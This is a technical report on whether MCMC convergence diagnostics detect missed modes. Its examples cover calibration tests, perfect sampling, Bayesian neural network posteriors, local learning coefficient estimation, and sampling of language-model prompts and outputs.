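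Talts and colleagues built simulation-based calibration on this fact in 2018. For each artificial data set, the user runs the sampler, keeps L roughly independent draws and counts how many of them are smaller than θ. If the sampler works, the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to L. Suppose every artificial data set led to a posterior with equal peaks at ±5, and the chains always stayed at +5. Half the time, θ would lie in the lower mode, below all of the sampler's draws, so about half of the counts would be 0. With L = 99, a working sampler would produce a count of 0 only 1% of the time. The same check applied to x² would miss the problem, because x² has the same distribution in both modes.

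Bidirectional Monte Carlo, from Grosse and colleagues in 2015, estimates the posterior's normalising constant, Z, with runs in two directions. A forward run starts from the prior and introduces the data gradually. Its estimate of Z is right on average, but the logarithm of the estimate tends to be too low. A reverse run starts from the exact draw from the posterior and removes the data gradually, and the logarithm of its estimate tends to be too high. The two therefore tend to bracket log Z, and tightly when they nearly agree. Grosse and colleagues later showed that the expected gap also limits how far the forward runs' final distribution can be from the posterior.

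Suppose one mode has 20% of the posterior probability, a forward run ends there only once in a thousand times, and the runs are otherwise perfect. A typical forward run then estimates Z at about 0.8 times its true value. A reverse run from the main mode gives the same estimate, so no gap appears. A reverse run from the missed mode gives 200 times the true value, which is the mode's share of the posterior divided by the chance that a forward run reaches it (0.2/0.001). Only one exact draw in five lands in the missed mode and reveals the problem, so the user has to repeat the test. With 20 similar data sets, the chance that every exact draw lands in the main mode is about 1%.

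This is an advantage over diagnostics that use only the sampler's own draws, because the exact draws reach modes in proportion to their probability, however hard those modes are for a chain to find. But both methods test the sampler on artificial data sets, not on the run at hand. The posterior for the real data may have modes that rarely appear with data simulated from the model, especially if the model is wrong. Simulating data from parameter values fitted to the real data makes the test more relevant, though those values may come from the sampler being tested. Neither method works directly when there is no way to produce an exact draw for the target.

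### The total mass of the target

If the user knows the total mass under the unnormalised density, the run at hand can itself reveal a missing mode. Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, demonstrates this on a two-dimensional target from Leman and colleagues:

h(x, y) = exp(−x²/2 − ((csc y)⁵ − x)²/2), for x and y between −10 and 10

Here csc y is 1/sin y. The density has six peaks, one near each value of y where sin y is 1 or −1, and it falls to zero between them.

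Roy first started two chains in one mode and two in another. The trace plots and Tool 1 both showed that the chains disagreed. Tool 1, a diagnostic by Dixit and Roy, estimates each chain's density and measures how much the densities differ. The largest difference was 104.89, and the cut-off was 0.06.

He then started all four chains in the same mode and ran each for 30,000 steps. R-hat for both coordinates fell below 1.1 within 3,000 steps, and a multivariate version did so within 6,000. Every chain passed Geweke's test and the Heidelberger–Welch test, which checks whether the running sum of the draws behaves as it would for a stationary series. The Raftery–Lewis diagnostic gave similar burn-in periods whether the chains were in one mode or two. The only warning, a slight one, was strong correlation between successive draws. The chains had multivariate effective sample sizes between 412 and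 469, which is low for 30,000 draws but suggests slow movement rather than five missing modes.

Dixit and Roy's Tool 2 did detect the failure. Let c be the normalising constant, the total of h over the whole space, and let p be a smooth density estimated from the draws. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is

KL = (average of log p − log h under p) + log c

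If the chain has covered the target, the divergence should be near zero. Setting it to zero and solving for c gives an estimate, ĉ, that depends only on places the chain visited. Tool 2 compares ĉ with a value c* from numerical integration:

T = |ĉ − c*| / c*

If the chain samples perfectly from a mode with share w, then p equals h/(wc) inside that mode, ĉ equals wc, and T equals 1 − w, which is the missed mass. Roy obtained T = 0.88 from one of the chains and concluded that it had missed 88% of the target. The six modes have equal probability by symmetry, so a chain that sampled only one mode would miss five sixths of the target, or 83%. Tool 2 slightly overestimated the missed mass, as expected, because any inaccuracy in the estimated density increases the divergence and lowers ĉ.

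The weak point is computing c*. Numerical integration evaluates h on a grid over the whole space, so it finds the modes that the chains missed, and the comparison only measures how much the chain left out. A grid over Roy's square with a spacing of 0.05 needs only about 160,000 points, but the same spacing in ten dimensions needs about 10²⁶. A coarser grid could miss a narrow mode, and density estimates also become unreliable in high dimensions.

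A user might instead estimate c* with another Monte Carlo method, but if that method misses the same modes as the chain, that estimate will agree with ĉ and T will be close to zero. Tool 2 is trustworthy only when the total comes from a source that does not share the chain's limitations, such as an exact formula.

### Proofs about the sampler

A mathematical analysis of the transition rule can put an upper limit on the error before the run starts. Hobert and Jones (2001), in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, explain how to derive such limits from two conditions. The drift condition requires a function V, typically large far from the centre of the target, that tends to decrease whenever the chain is outside a central set C. The minorization condition requires that from every point in C, the next step is, with probability at least δ,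 a draw from one fixed distribution that does not depend on the point. The chain therefore keeps returning to C, and on each visit it has a probability of at least δ of moving to a point that does not depend on where it was. Together the conditions give an upper limit on the distance between the chain's distribution and the target after t steps. The "honest" burn-in is the first t at which this limit is small enough, for example below 0.01.

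In Roy's example, the target is the exponential density e^(−x), and the sampler draws proposals from an exponential density with rate θ, regardless of its current position. If θ = 0.5, the proposal density is at least half of the target density everywhere, so C can be the whole space and δ is 0.5. The distance from the target after t steps is then at most 0.5^t, which is below 0.01 after seven steps. If θ = 5, the sampler proposes large values too rarely for any such bound to exist. A 1,000-step chain still passed the Geweke and Heidelberger–Welch tests, although its trace plot showed that it often got stuck. Even after more than 320,000 steps, the estimated mean was 0.778, while the true mean is 1.

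These bounds do cover unvisited modes, because the distance accounts for every event, including the chain being in such a mode. For the earlier target with regions A and B, a chain that starts in A needs about 600 million steps before the distance falls below 0.01. A correct analysis would therefore reject a million-step run that looked perfect. But the analyst has to establish δ for every point in C, which requires understanding the density in places the chain may never visit. Roy warns that the bounds may be hard to find or very conservative. Many published proofs establish only geometric ergodicity, meaning that the error shrinks by at least some constant factor per step. The chain on A and B also has this property, but its factor is 0.999999995.

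Perfect sampling avoids burn-in by producing exact draws. *Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics* (Propp and Wilson, 1996) introduced the best-known method, coupling from the past. The user starts a chain in every possible state at some past time −T and runs them all to time 0 with the same random numbers. If they all end in the same state, that state is an exact draw from the target. A chain that had been running forever would have been in one of the starting states at time −T, so it would have ended in the same state too. If the chains have not all merged, the user starts again from −2T, reusing the old random numbers for the steps from −T to 0.

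Craiu and Meng (2024), in *Perfecting MCMC Sampling*, illustrate this with a walk on four states, 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4. The walk moves up or down one state at a time and stays put if the move would leave the list. One chain starts from each state, and all four make the same random moves. Suppose the last move is down. If the chains start just before that move, they end in three different states. If they start one step earlier and that earlier move is up, they still end in three. With three upward moves before the final downward one, every chain reaches 4 and then drops to 2, so the exact draw is 2.

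This procedure cannot return a false result by missing a mode, because it starts chains in every mode and returns nothing until they have all merged. With regions A and B, even the best coupling has only a 5 in a billion chance per step of merging a chain in A with one in B, so a draw would take about 200 million steps on average, a delay the user would notice.

Following chains from every state is difficult when there are too many states to list. Some samplers preserve an order among the states, so a chain that starts above another never falls below it. The user then only needs to run the highest and lowest chains, because all the others stay between them. Propp and Wilson used this for the Ising model, a grid of magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. For other samplers, researchers construct bounding chains, which track a set that must contain every chain. Coupling from the past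 also requires uniform ergodicity, meaning the chain approaches its target at a rate that does not depend on where it starts. Craiu and Meng know of no universal method for making the chains merge in a reasonable time, and do not believe one exists.

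## What do the diagnostics show when the samples are network weights?

When each draw is a complete neural network, the user can compute R-hat in weight space, from the network's parameters, or in function space, from its outputs on chosen inputs. The two often give different results. Many settings of the weights produce exactly the same outputs, so chains can be in separate modes and still make the same predictions. R-hat for the weights can also be close to 1 when the predictions differ between chains.

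### Copies of the same network

A hidden unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed curve (the activation function) and passes the result on through further weights. A small network with one input and two hidden units might compute

f(x) = b₁ tanh(a₁x) + b₂ tanh(a₂x)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If we swap a₁ with a₂ and b₁ with b₂, the two terms change places and f stays the same. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of h units has h! possible orders, so each mode has h! equivalent copies. That is about 2 × 10¹³ copies for 16 units, and about 4 × 10²⁶ for two layers of 16. The tanh curve adds more, because flipping the signs of a₁ and b₁ together also leaves f unchanged. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, cite earlier work that puts the number of symmetric modes above 10²⁰⁰ even for small networks.

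The copies fit the data equally well, and the usual priors treat all hidden units alike, so every copy has the same posterior density. Suppose a₁ and a₂ fit the data best at values of 3 and 1, in either order, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a chain. If two chains settle in one order and two in the other, R-hat for a₁ is about 11.6, even though all four chains make the same predictions.

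If a chain stays in one of the 2 × 10¹³ copies for a layer of 16 units, it misses nearly all of the posterior, so ε is almost 1. This does not distort estimates of the network's behaviour, because the missed networks produce the same outputs as the visited ones. For any question about outputs, we can therefore count all the copies as one mode, and only modes that cannot be turned into one another by relabelling units matter.

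R-hat for the weights can also be too low. For example, a sampler for a single hidden unit, f(x) = b tanh(ax), might have an extra move that flips the signs of a and b together. One chain could alternate between a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, which both give tanh(x), while another alternates between a = 1, b = −1 and a = −1, b = 1, which both give −tanh(x). In both chains each weight is 1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so R-hat is 1 for a and for b, even though the chains make opposite predictions. A check on both weights jointly, such as R*, could distinguish the chains.

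Sommer and colleagues describe a more common source of false reassurance, which is averaging R-hat over all the weights. In their seven-layer network, the chains stayed in separate modes in the first layer, moved around much more in the deeper layers, and moved less again in the last. They suggest that units close to the input have less freedom to exchange roles. Because R-hat divides by the within-chain variance, it is lower in the layers where the chains move more. The average can therefore suggest that the whole network has converged when the first layer has not.

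### R-hat for the outputs

The user can remove the effect of symmetry by feeding a fixed input to every sampled network and computing R-hat from the outputs. Equivalent copies of a network give the same output, so differences in their weights cannot raise this R-hat. The result depends on which inputs and outputs the user monitors.

One option is to compute R-hat for every prediction on a set of test inputs and look at the distribution of values. Another is to reduce each network to a single score on the test set, such as its typical prediction error or the log-likelihood of the correct answers. Sommer and colleagues computed R-hat for both scores on the same chains. It was fairly close to 1.1 for the prediction error, but often considerably higher for the log-likelihood, which also depends on how confident the predictions are. A single score can miss differences between chains, since two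 chains may have the same average error but make their mistakes on different inputs.

Random noise in the monitored quantity can also hide disagreement between chains. In regression, this can happen when the quantity is a random draw from each sampled network's predicted distribution instead of the network's prediction. Suppose the chains' average predictions for one input have a variance of 0.01 and the predictions within each chain have a variance of 0.0025. R-hat for the predictions is then about 2.2. If the model assumes measurement noise with a variance of 1, R-hat for the random draws is only about 1.005. Monitoring the prediction before the noise is added is better for finding modes.

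R-hat computed on network outputs compares chains only at the chosen inputs. The networks f(x) = x and f(x) = x + 5 max(0, x − 1) agree for every x up to 1. If all the monitored inputs lie in that range, however many there are, R-hat cannot distinguish a chain that samples the first network from a chain that samples the second, even though their outputs at x = 2 are 2 and 7.

### Sixty million passes over the data

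*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) compared R-hat in the two spaces on networks of a more realistic size. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion across the log density before accepting or rejecting the final position. Most samplers for neural networks estimate the slope of the log density from a small random part of the training data to save time. Izmailov and colleagues used all of the data at every step and spread the work over 512 specialized processors.

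Three chains, each started from different random weights, sampled the weights of a 20-layer image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each draw required 70,248 simulation steps. The first 50 draws of each chain were discarded and the next 240 were kept. Together, the three chains took more computation than 60 million ordinary training passes over the data. Another three chains, with 400 retained draws each, sampled the weights of a network that judges whether a film review is positive.

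In function space, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities in the image task and 98% in the review task. In weight space, most R-hat values were small, but some were so large that the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that HMC mixes surprisingly well in function space, and better than in weight space. With the same total amount of computing, predictions from two or three chains were only slightly better than predictions from one.

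They also plotted the posterior density on a plane through three draws from a single chain. The draws appeared to lie on three separate peaks. A chain like this is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes, so they inferred that the peaks are connected outside the plane and belong to one region. This report counts that region as one mode, even though it contains networks with quite different predictions.

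This is good evidence that separate chains reached similar distributions of predictions on most test inputs, but weaker evidence that they covered the posterior. A limit of 1.1 is lenient, and 9% of the image probabilities still did not meet it. Three random starts could also all lead to the same kind of region.

The R-hat values were computed on ordinary test images, so they don't show whether the chains agree on images with added noise, blur or other corruptions. On corrupted images, the HMC networks did worse than conventionally trained ones, and when the corruption was severe, even a single conventional network beat the whole HMC ensemble. The exact posterior might generalize just as badly, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the chains missed a mode.

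### Should chains have to agree?

Sommer and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with smaller networks. They fitted regression models to six datasets, with up to 12 chains per model and up to 8,000 draws per chain. Even when the combined predictions were accurate and well calibrated, individual chains settled at different levels of predictive quality. They argue that a function-space diagnostic should not penalize this, because a sampler has to visit different modes to work well.

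They therefore judge each chain on its own. Their chain-wise R-hat compares four parts of one chain, and it was close to 1.1 or lower in models that performed well. They also plot how well a chain's draws so far predict held-out data, and stop the chain when the curve levels off. Comparing these curves can still reveal a chain that does much worse than the others.

These checks can show that a chain has settled, but not how much weight to give chains that have settled in different modes. Every chain-wise R-hat could be 1.00 while the pooled estimate depends on how many chains happened to end up in each mode. We would therefore also report the ordinary function-space R-hat, because a high value is a sign of this dependence.

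In these experiments, many chains for networks with the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for every negative input, got stuck near their starting weights almost immediately. On two of the datasets, with networks of three hidden layers of 32 units, none of the ReLU chains predicted better than a simple linear model, and only 31% and 39% of the tanh chains did. In several comparisons, Sommer and colleagues kept only the chains that beat the linear model. This is a sensible way to remove broken chains, but it would also remove a genuine mode whose networks predict badly, and a user who wants to know how often networks behave badly needs that mode.

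Their solution is to train several networks in the ordinary way and start a chain from each. No model with these starts did worse than the linear one, and the warm-up took 100 steps instead of 10,000. On a dataset of aerofoil noise measurements, the average error fell from 0.24 for the trained networks alone to 0.21 after sampling around them. But finding the modes now depends on the training procedure, so a mode that training rarely reaches will rarely appear in the sample, even if it has a large share of the posterior.

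A dozen chains can give good predictions even when there are more than 10²⁰⁰ modes, partly because equivalent copies of a mode need no separate visits. Sommer and colleagues add that the deeper layers are well connected, so perhaps only a few distinct modes in the early layers need separate chains. They also cite Wiese and colleagues, who ran more than 1,200 chains and found that predictive performance stopped improving early on. This suggests that most further chains led to networks with similar average performance on the test data. It does not rule out a mode that the starting rule rarely reaches, or one whose networks behave differently only on inputs outside the test set.

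### Good outputs and troubled weights

The same split between the two spaces appears in newer work with current diagnostics. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) propose priors that give each hidden unit a limited amount of variance to divide among its incoming weights. Most weights then shrink towards zero and a few stay large. Using networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, they compared two such priors with a Gaussian prior and the regularized horseshoe, an established prior that also favours small weights.

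For the convergence checks, they ran four chains on simulated regression data, each with 5,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 draws. The table gives the results for the smallest dataset, of 100 observations. The R-hat column is for the network's outputs, and the other two columns are for the sampled parameters.

| Prior | Largest R-hat for outputs | Reported ratio of divergences to draws | Reported ratio of median bulk-ESS to draws |
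|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.001 | 0.004 | 0.895 |
| Regularized horseshoe | 1.002 | 0.007 | 0.717 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 1.005 | 0.586 | 0.236 |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 1.021 | 0.346 | 0.235 |

A divergence occurs when the simulated particle's path becomes numerically unstable, usually because the density curves too sharply for the step size. Divergences can indicate that the chain has trouble entering a nearby region. The sampler records them while computing the path, and the user could not recover them from the accepted draws alone. With the Dirichlet horseshoe, the output R-hat meets even the strict limit of 1.01, but the divergences suggest that the chains may all be failing to enter the same regions.

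Arnstad and colleagues tried smaller steps, longer simulated paths and changes to the model. These generally improved the diagnostics for the weights without appreciably changing the predictions. They take this as a sign that the poor diagnostics reflect the general difficulty of sampling neural networks rather than a flaw in their method. This is reasonable for predictions on similar inputs, because changing the settings could have exposed an error and did not. The result is less reassuring about distant modes, because smaller steps do not help a chain reach them.

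Some of their other results depend on the weights themselves. In one experiment, they average the absolute value of each connection's weight over all the draws and remove the connections with the smallest averages. If two chains have the same hidden units in different orders, the average for one connection mixes the weights of unrelated units. The chains' outputs can agree even when this happens, so such an estimate needs diagnostics for the weights, or a step that first puts the units in a common order.

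### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The modes discussed so far could differ only by relabelling, or in how well their networks predict. Networks can also learn different rules that give the same answers on ordinary test data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a clear example when they took BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further in 100 separate runs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same BERT weights and used the same training examples, differing only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

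On ordinary test examples, the accuracy of the 100 networks ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to expose networks that rely on shallow rules, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. That rule fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the networks. In another of the test's 30 categories, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

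Suppose a posterior contains two modes whose networks both score 84% on ordinary examples, but 60% and 5% on the swapped sentences. If the chains miss the 5% mode and it holds 30% of the probability, the estimate for ordinary examples has no error, but the estimate for swapped sentences is too high by 0.3 × 55, or 16.5 percentage points. R-hat for ordinary accuracy would be unhelpful even if some chains reached the second mode, because both modes have the same accuracy. R-hat for each label separately might detect some differences, since a pair of McCoy's networks disagreed on about 680 of the 9,815 ordinary examples. But a user who looked at those disagreements would not know that they were related to swapped subjects and objects.

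Some of the variation in test scores between training runs is chance, because the test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this chance variation from real differences between the trained networks by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for the whole distribution of such examples was only 0.21. The 15% of its runs that did best on one set of examples did only 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation came from real differences between the networks. A range of 66 points on swapped sentences is much too large to be explained by chance variation of this size.

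In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja and colleagues studied whether the different rules correspond to separate regions of weight space. Two trained networks are connected if the loss stays low along the path between them. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that dividing McCoy's 100 networks by connectivity gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by their results on the word-overlap examples. The networks that use sentence structure lie in one basin of low loss, and those that rely on shared words lie in another.

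Relabelled hidden units can't explain this result, because relabelling doesn't change a network's answers on any test. It is less certain whether the basins are also separate modes for a sampler. The three draws that Izmailov and colleagues plotted also seemed to lie on isolated peaks, but a single chain had visited all of them. Even if a barrier blocks the direct path between two networks, a longer path may go around it. To find out, someone would have to run chains from both groups and see whether they cross.

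The 100 networks are also not draws from a posterior. The proportion of training runs that learn a particular rule depends on the training procedure and may differ from the rule's posterior probability. The networks do show that training from random starts can produce very different behaviour with nearly identical test scores. A small number of runs may not find every kind of behaviour. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment by Liška and colleagues in which only a small number of 5,000 recurrent networks could combine learned operations in new ways.

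### Starting every chain from one checkpoint

Some researchers deliberately sample only the neighbourhood of one trained network. They begin at a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, and use the draws to measure how the loss changes nearby. The loss, L, measures how badly the network fits the data. The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which updates the weights w by

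w_new = w + (s/2)g + √s z

Here s is the step size, g is the slope of the log density estimated from a random part of the training data, and z is fresh normal noise. SGLD takes every step without an accept-or-reject test. To keep the chain near the checkpoint w₀, researchers use a target density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w₀‖²/2)

where n is the number of training examples, β controls how strongly the loss counts, and γ sets how strongly the target pulls the weights back to w₀.

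One use is to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ. Suppose we measure the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like c^λ. If the loss rises like a bowl in all d directions, λ is d/2. If some changes to the weights have no effect on the loss, λ is smaller. For example, a loss of w₁² in a model with two weights gives λ = 1/2 instead of 1, because w₂ has no effect. The estimate of λ is

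nβ × (average loss over the draws − loss at w₀)

In a simple bowl, each of the d directions contributes 1/2 to this estimate on average, for a total of d/2. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes how researchers track the LLC during training, when changes in it correspond to changes in what the model can do. Researchers have done such work on language models with 100 million parameters.

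Chains that start at one checkpoint may agree closely, but their agreement is evidence only about the weights near that checkpoint. A hundred chains started from one of McCoy's word-matching networks could agree on every measurement and still give no information about the networks that use sentence structure. That is fine if the user wanted to study one checkpoint, but it would be an error to present the result as a property of every network that the same training could produce.

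The shared start also weakens R-hat as a check on the neighbourhood itself, because the starts are not overdispersed. Nested R-hat does not help, because there are no groups with different starts to compare.

The loss makes this problem worse because it sums contributions from many directions. Suppose 100,000 directions each contribute 1/2 on average at equilibrium, so the correct estimate is 50,000. If the chains are only halfway to that value, a single draw from any chain gives about 25,000, with a standard deviation of only about 110. The chains then agree to within about half a percent, even though their estimate is half the correct value. Split R-hat or a trace plot would reveal the problem if the loss were still rising visibly, but if the rise were very slow, the traces would look level.

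### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true LLC of most networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from deep linear networks. These have several layers but no activation function, so they only multiply the input by one matrix after another. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, which gives the loss flat directions like those of ordinary networks, and recent mathematical results let us calculate the exact LLC. The benchmark covers networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters at their most degenerate points, where the LLC is lowest, and networks with up to about 10,000 parameters at more typical points.

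Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers. Each could get the average estimate right at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs broke down at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step for each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. At typical points, SGLD's estimates were accurate, while those from the two adaptive samplers were too high. At the most degenerate points, SGLD's estimates were consistently low.

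They recommend RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, the loss trace has big spikes, and the estimate is orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest value theory allows. This limit is a useful check because it does not come from the samples. AdamSGLD gets worse more gradually, and its loss traces do not clearly show that the step size is too large.

On a small four-layer language model, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned no valid number, while SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate estimate with no obvious warning. The model's true LLC is unknown, so this comparison measured only stability, not accuracy. Like artificial data with a known answer, the benchmark supports the choice of sampler by testing it on other targets, which may or may not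 resemble the one at hand.

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran a single chain for each estimate in the benchmark because they preferred to use the computing time for more networks. Their published checks therefore don't compare chains on the same network. The checks are loss traces, the share of runs that fail numerically, the errors against known values, and how often the estimates rank networks correctly. A single chain is reasonable for a benchmark, where the true answer is available. On a real model, additional chains would show how much the estimate varies from run to run, but not whether all the chains share an error.

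Proofs that SGLD converges to its target offer little help here, because most assume that the slope of the log density grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. When it fails, the chain can diverge. For example, with a one-dimensional density proportional to exp(−w⁴) and step size s, the update without noise is w − 2sw³. If s = 0.01, a chain at w = 11 moves to about −15.6 and then to about 60, overshooting by more each time. An accept-or-reject test would stop this, but SGLD does not have one.

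The good results on the benchmark therefore lack a theoretical explanation. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open problem what determines the region that these chains effectively explore. The pull towards the checkpoint has no sharp boundary, and a short run with small steps may cover only part of the area that γ allows. Two studies that start from the same checkpoint can measure different neighbourhoods if their step sizes, run lengths or values of γ differ.

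## What do they show when the samples are prompts or outputs of a trained model?

Sampling answers to a fixed prompt from a language model token by token does not require MCMC. The answers are independent, and each is an exact draw from the model's distribution because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So there is no mixing to check, and the ESS equals the number of answers.

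A sample of independent draws can still miss rare answers, although a count of zero puts an upper limit on their rate. The limit applies only to the prompts used. If a behaviour appears only when people ask about medication, a million answers to cooking questions will not reveal it. Many programs also draw only from the most likely tokens at each step (the top-k and top-p options), which gives some answers a probability of exactly zero. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, turned both options off to avoid altering the distribution under study.

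MCMC becomes useful when the target is a reweighted version of the model's distribution. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescale to get the power distribution. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Raising each next-token probability to the same power and rescaling, as low-temperature sampling does, gives a different distribution. Suppose a model gives the answer AB 45% of the time and BA and BB 27.5% each. With α = 2, AB has a probability of 57% under the power distribution. Low-temperature sampling squares the first-token probabilities, 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, and produces AB only 40% of the time because it doesn't account for B's probability being split between two answers. Drawing directly from the power distribution would require summing over every continuation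 of every candidate token, which is infeasible for long answers.

### One step of a text-editing chain

Wu and Hilton's chain, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, edits prompts. Its target is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T)

where p(x) is the probability of prompt x under the original distribution, M(x) is the score that the model gives the rare token after that prompt, and T controls how strongly the target favours high scores. Each step works as follows:

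1. Choose a random position in the prompt.
2. Use the gradient of the score to estimate how each possible replacement at that position would change it.
3. Draw a replacement, favouring tokens that are common in the original distribution and have a high estimated score.
4. Run the model on the edited prompt x′ and compute r = [p(x′)/p(x)] × exp((M(x′) − M(x))/T) × [chance of proposing x from x′ / chance of proposing x′ from x].
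5. Accept or reject the edit by the usual Metropolis–Hastings rule, with r as the ratio.

Suppose T is 1, the old and new tokens are equally common, and the edit raises the score by 1. If the sampler proposes this edit 10% of the time but would propose the reverse edit only 2% of the time, r is e × 0.2, or about 0.54.

Wu and Hilton ran 32 chains for each rare token, discarded the first 1,024 steps and kept 2,048 prompts from each chain. To undo the tilt, they gave each prompt the weight exp(−M(x)/T). Their estimate was the total weight of the prompts that produced the rare token divided by the total weight of all prompts.

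If every chain stays in some region of prompts, the weights cancel the tilt within that region, and the estimate approaches the rate among original prompts from that region. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low. Suppose a family of prompts makes up a thousandth of the original distribution and produces the token once in 10,000 cases, while no other prompt produces it. The true rate is then one in ten million. Chains confined to the family would give an estimate a thousand times higher, and chains that never enter it would give zero.

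Wu and Hilton reported no R-hat or ESS. They used a better check, running the models on about 4.3 billion random prompts and counting how often each token was produced. This was feasible because the models had at most four layers. For the rarest tokens, even this count is noisy. A token with a rate of one in a billion would appear only about four times, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, put the relative error of such a reference rate at about 48%. They also found that the chain's estimates for the rarest tokens often collapsed to zero because it found no prompt that produced the token.

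### What a summary can hide

To compute R-hat for a set of texts, the user must turn each text into a number. The obvious choices are its log probability, its length and a score for some behaviour. But very different texts can have the same number. A 600-token text with an average probability of 90% per token has about the same total probability, roughly e^(−63), as a 60-token text with an average of 35%. The longer text could be a careful solution or a phrase repeated until the length limit, since a model that has started repeating itself often gives the next repetition a high probability.

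*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found this kind of text when it applied Karan and Du's sampler to 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Two chains could agree on log probability while one produced solutions and the other produced repetitive text. Measuring repetition would reveal the difference, but only if the user thought to do so beforehand.

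Answer length can be just as uninformative. On one benchmark, Karan and Du report average lengths of 679 tokens for their sampler and 671 for a model trained by reinforcement learning. But the trained model's answers had much more concentrated log probabilities than the sampler's, and the model solved fewer problems when given repeated attempts.

Some researchers replace R-hat with their own measure. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) sorts the generated texts by the concepts they contain and tracks how much each iteration changes the running totals. It acknowledges that this measure must shrink over time because the totals are cumulative. After 1,000 texts, one more text can't change any category's share by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if the chain has missed most of the categories. The paper rejects R-hat on the grounds that it requires several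 chains and a known target distribution, but only the first of these is a requirement.

### Colours chosen by GPT-4

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) used R-hat in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, a study of which colours GPT-4 associates with six objects, including lemons, strawberries and lavender. At each step, their program showed GPT-4 the current colour and a proposed one, written as numbers for hue, saturation and lightness, and asked which matched the object better. GPT-4's choice replaced the usual accept-or-reject rule. The chain targets p, GPT-4's colour distribution for the object, if GPT-4 chooses the new colour with probability p(new)/(p(new) + p(old)).

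Each object had four chains of 500 steps, and an R-hat of 1.1 or less counted as convergence. In a second method, Gibbs sampling, GPT-4 filled in one missing number at a time. Those chains typically stabilized within ten iterations, while the chains based on choices converged more slowly.

The choice-based chains had some protection against missed modes, because a tenth of their proposals were uniform draws from the whole colour space. The four chains had about 200 such proposals in total. A separate group of colours that fills 1% of the space would receive about two of them on average, with a 13% chance of receiving none. Uniform proposals work much less well for text, because nearly every random string of tokens is nonsense.

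The two methods should have the same target, but they gave different results. Zhu and colleagues measured how far each method's colours were from human choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. For lavender the distance was 0.81 with choices and 0.97 with Gibbs sampling, and for eggshell it was 0.96 and 0.87. Some of the difference may be noise, since the researchers spread 500 draws over a grid of 1,800 cells. GPT-4's answers may also not follow the probability rules that the methods assume. R-hat cannot test this, because chains that all use the same wrong rule can agree perfectly.

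### Chains that search for probable answers

Karan and Du build each answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, their chain makes ten proposals, each of which picks a random point in the text so far and regenerates everything after it. On 500 competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of one seven-billion-parameter model from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for low-temperature sampling. Their evidence that ten proposals are enough is that accuracy rises up to that number and then levels off, but it would also level off if the chains had got stuck.

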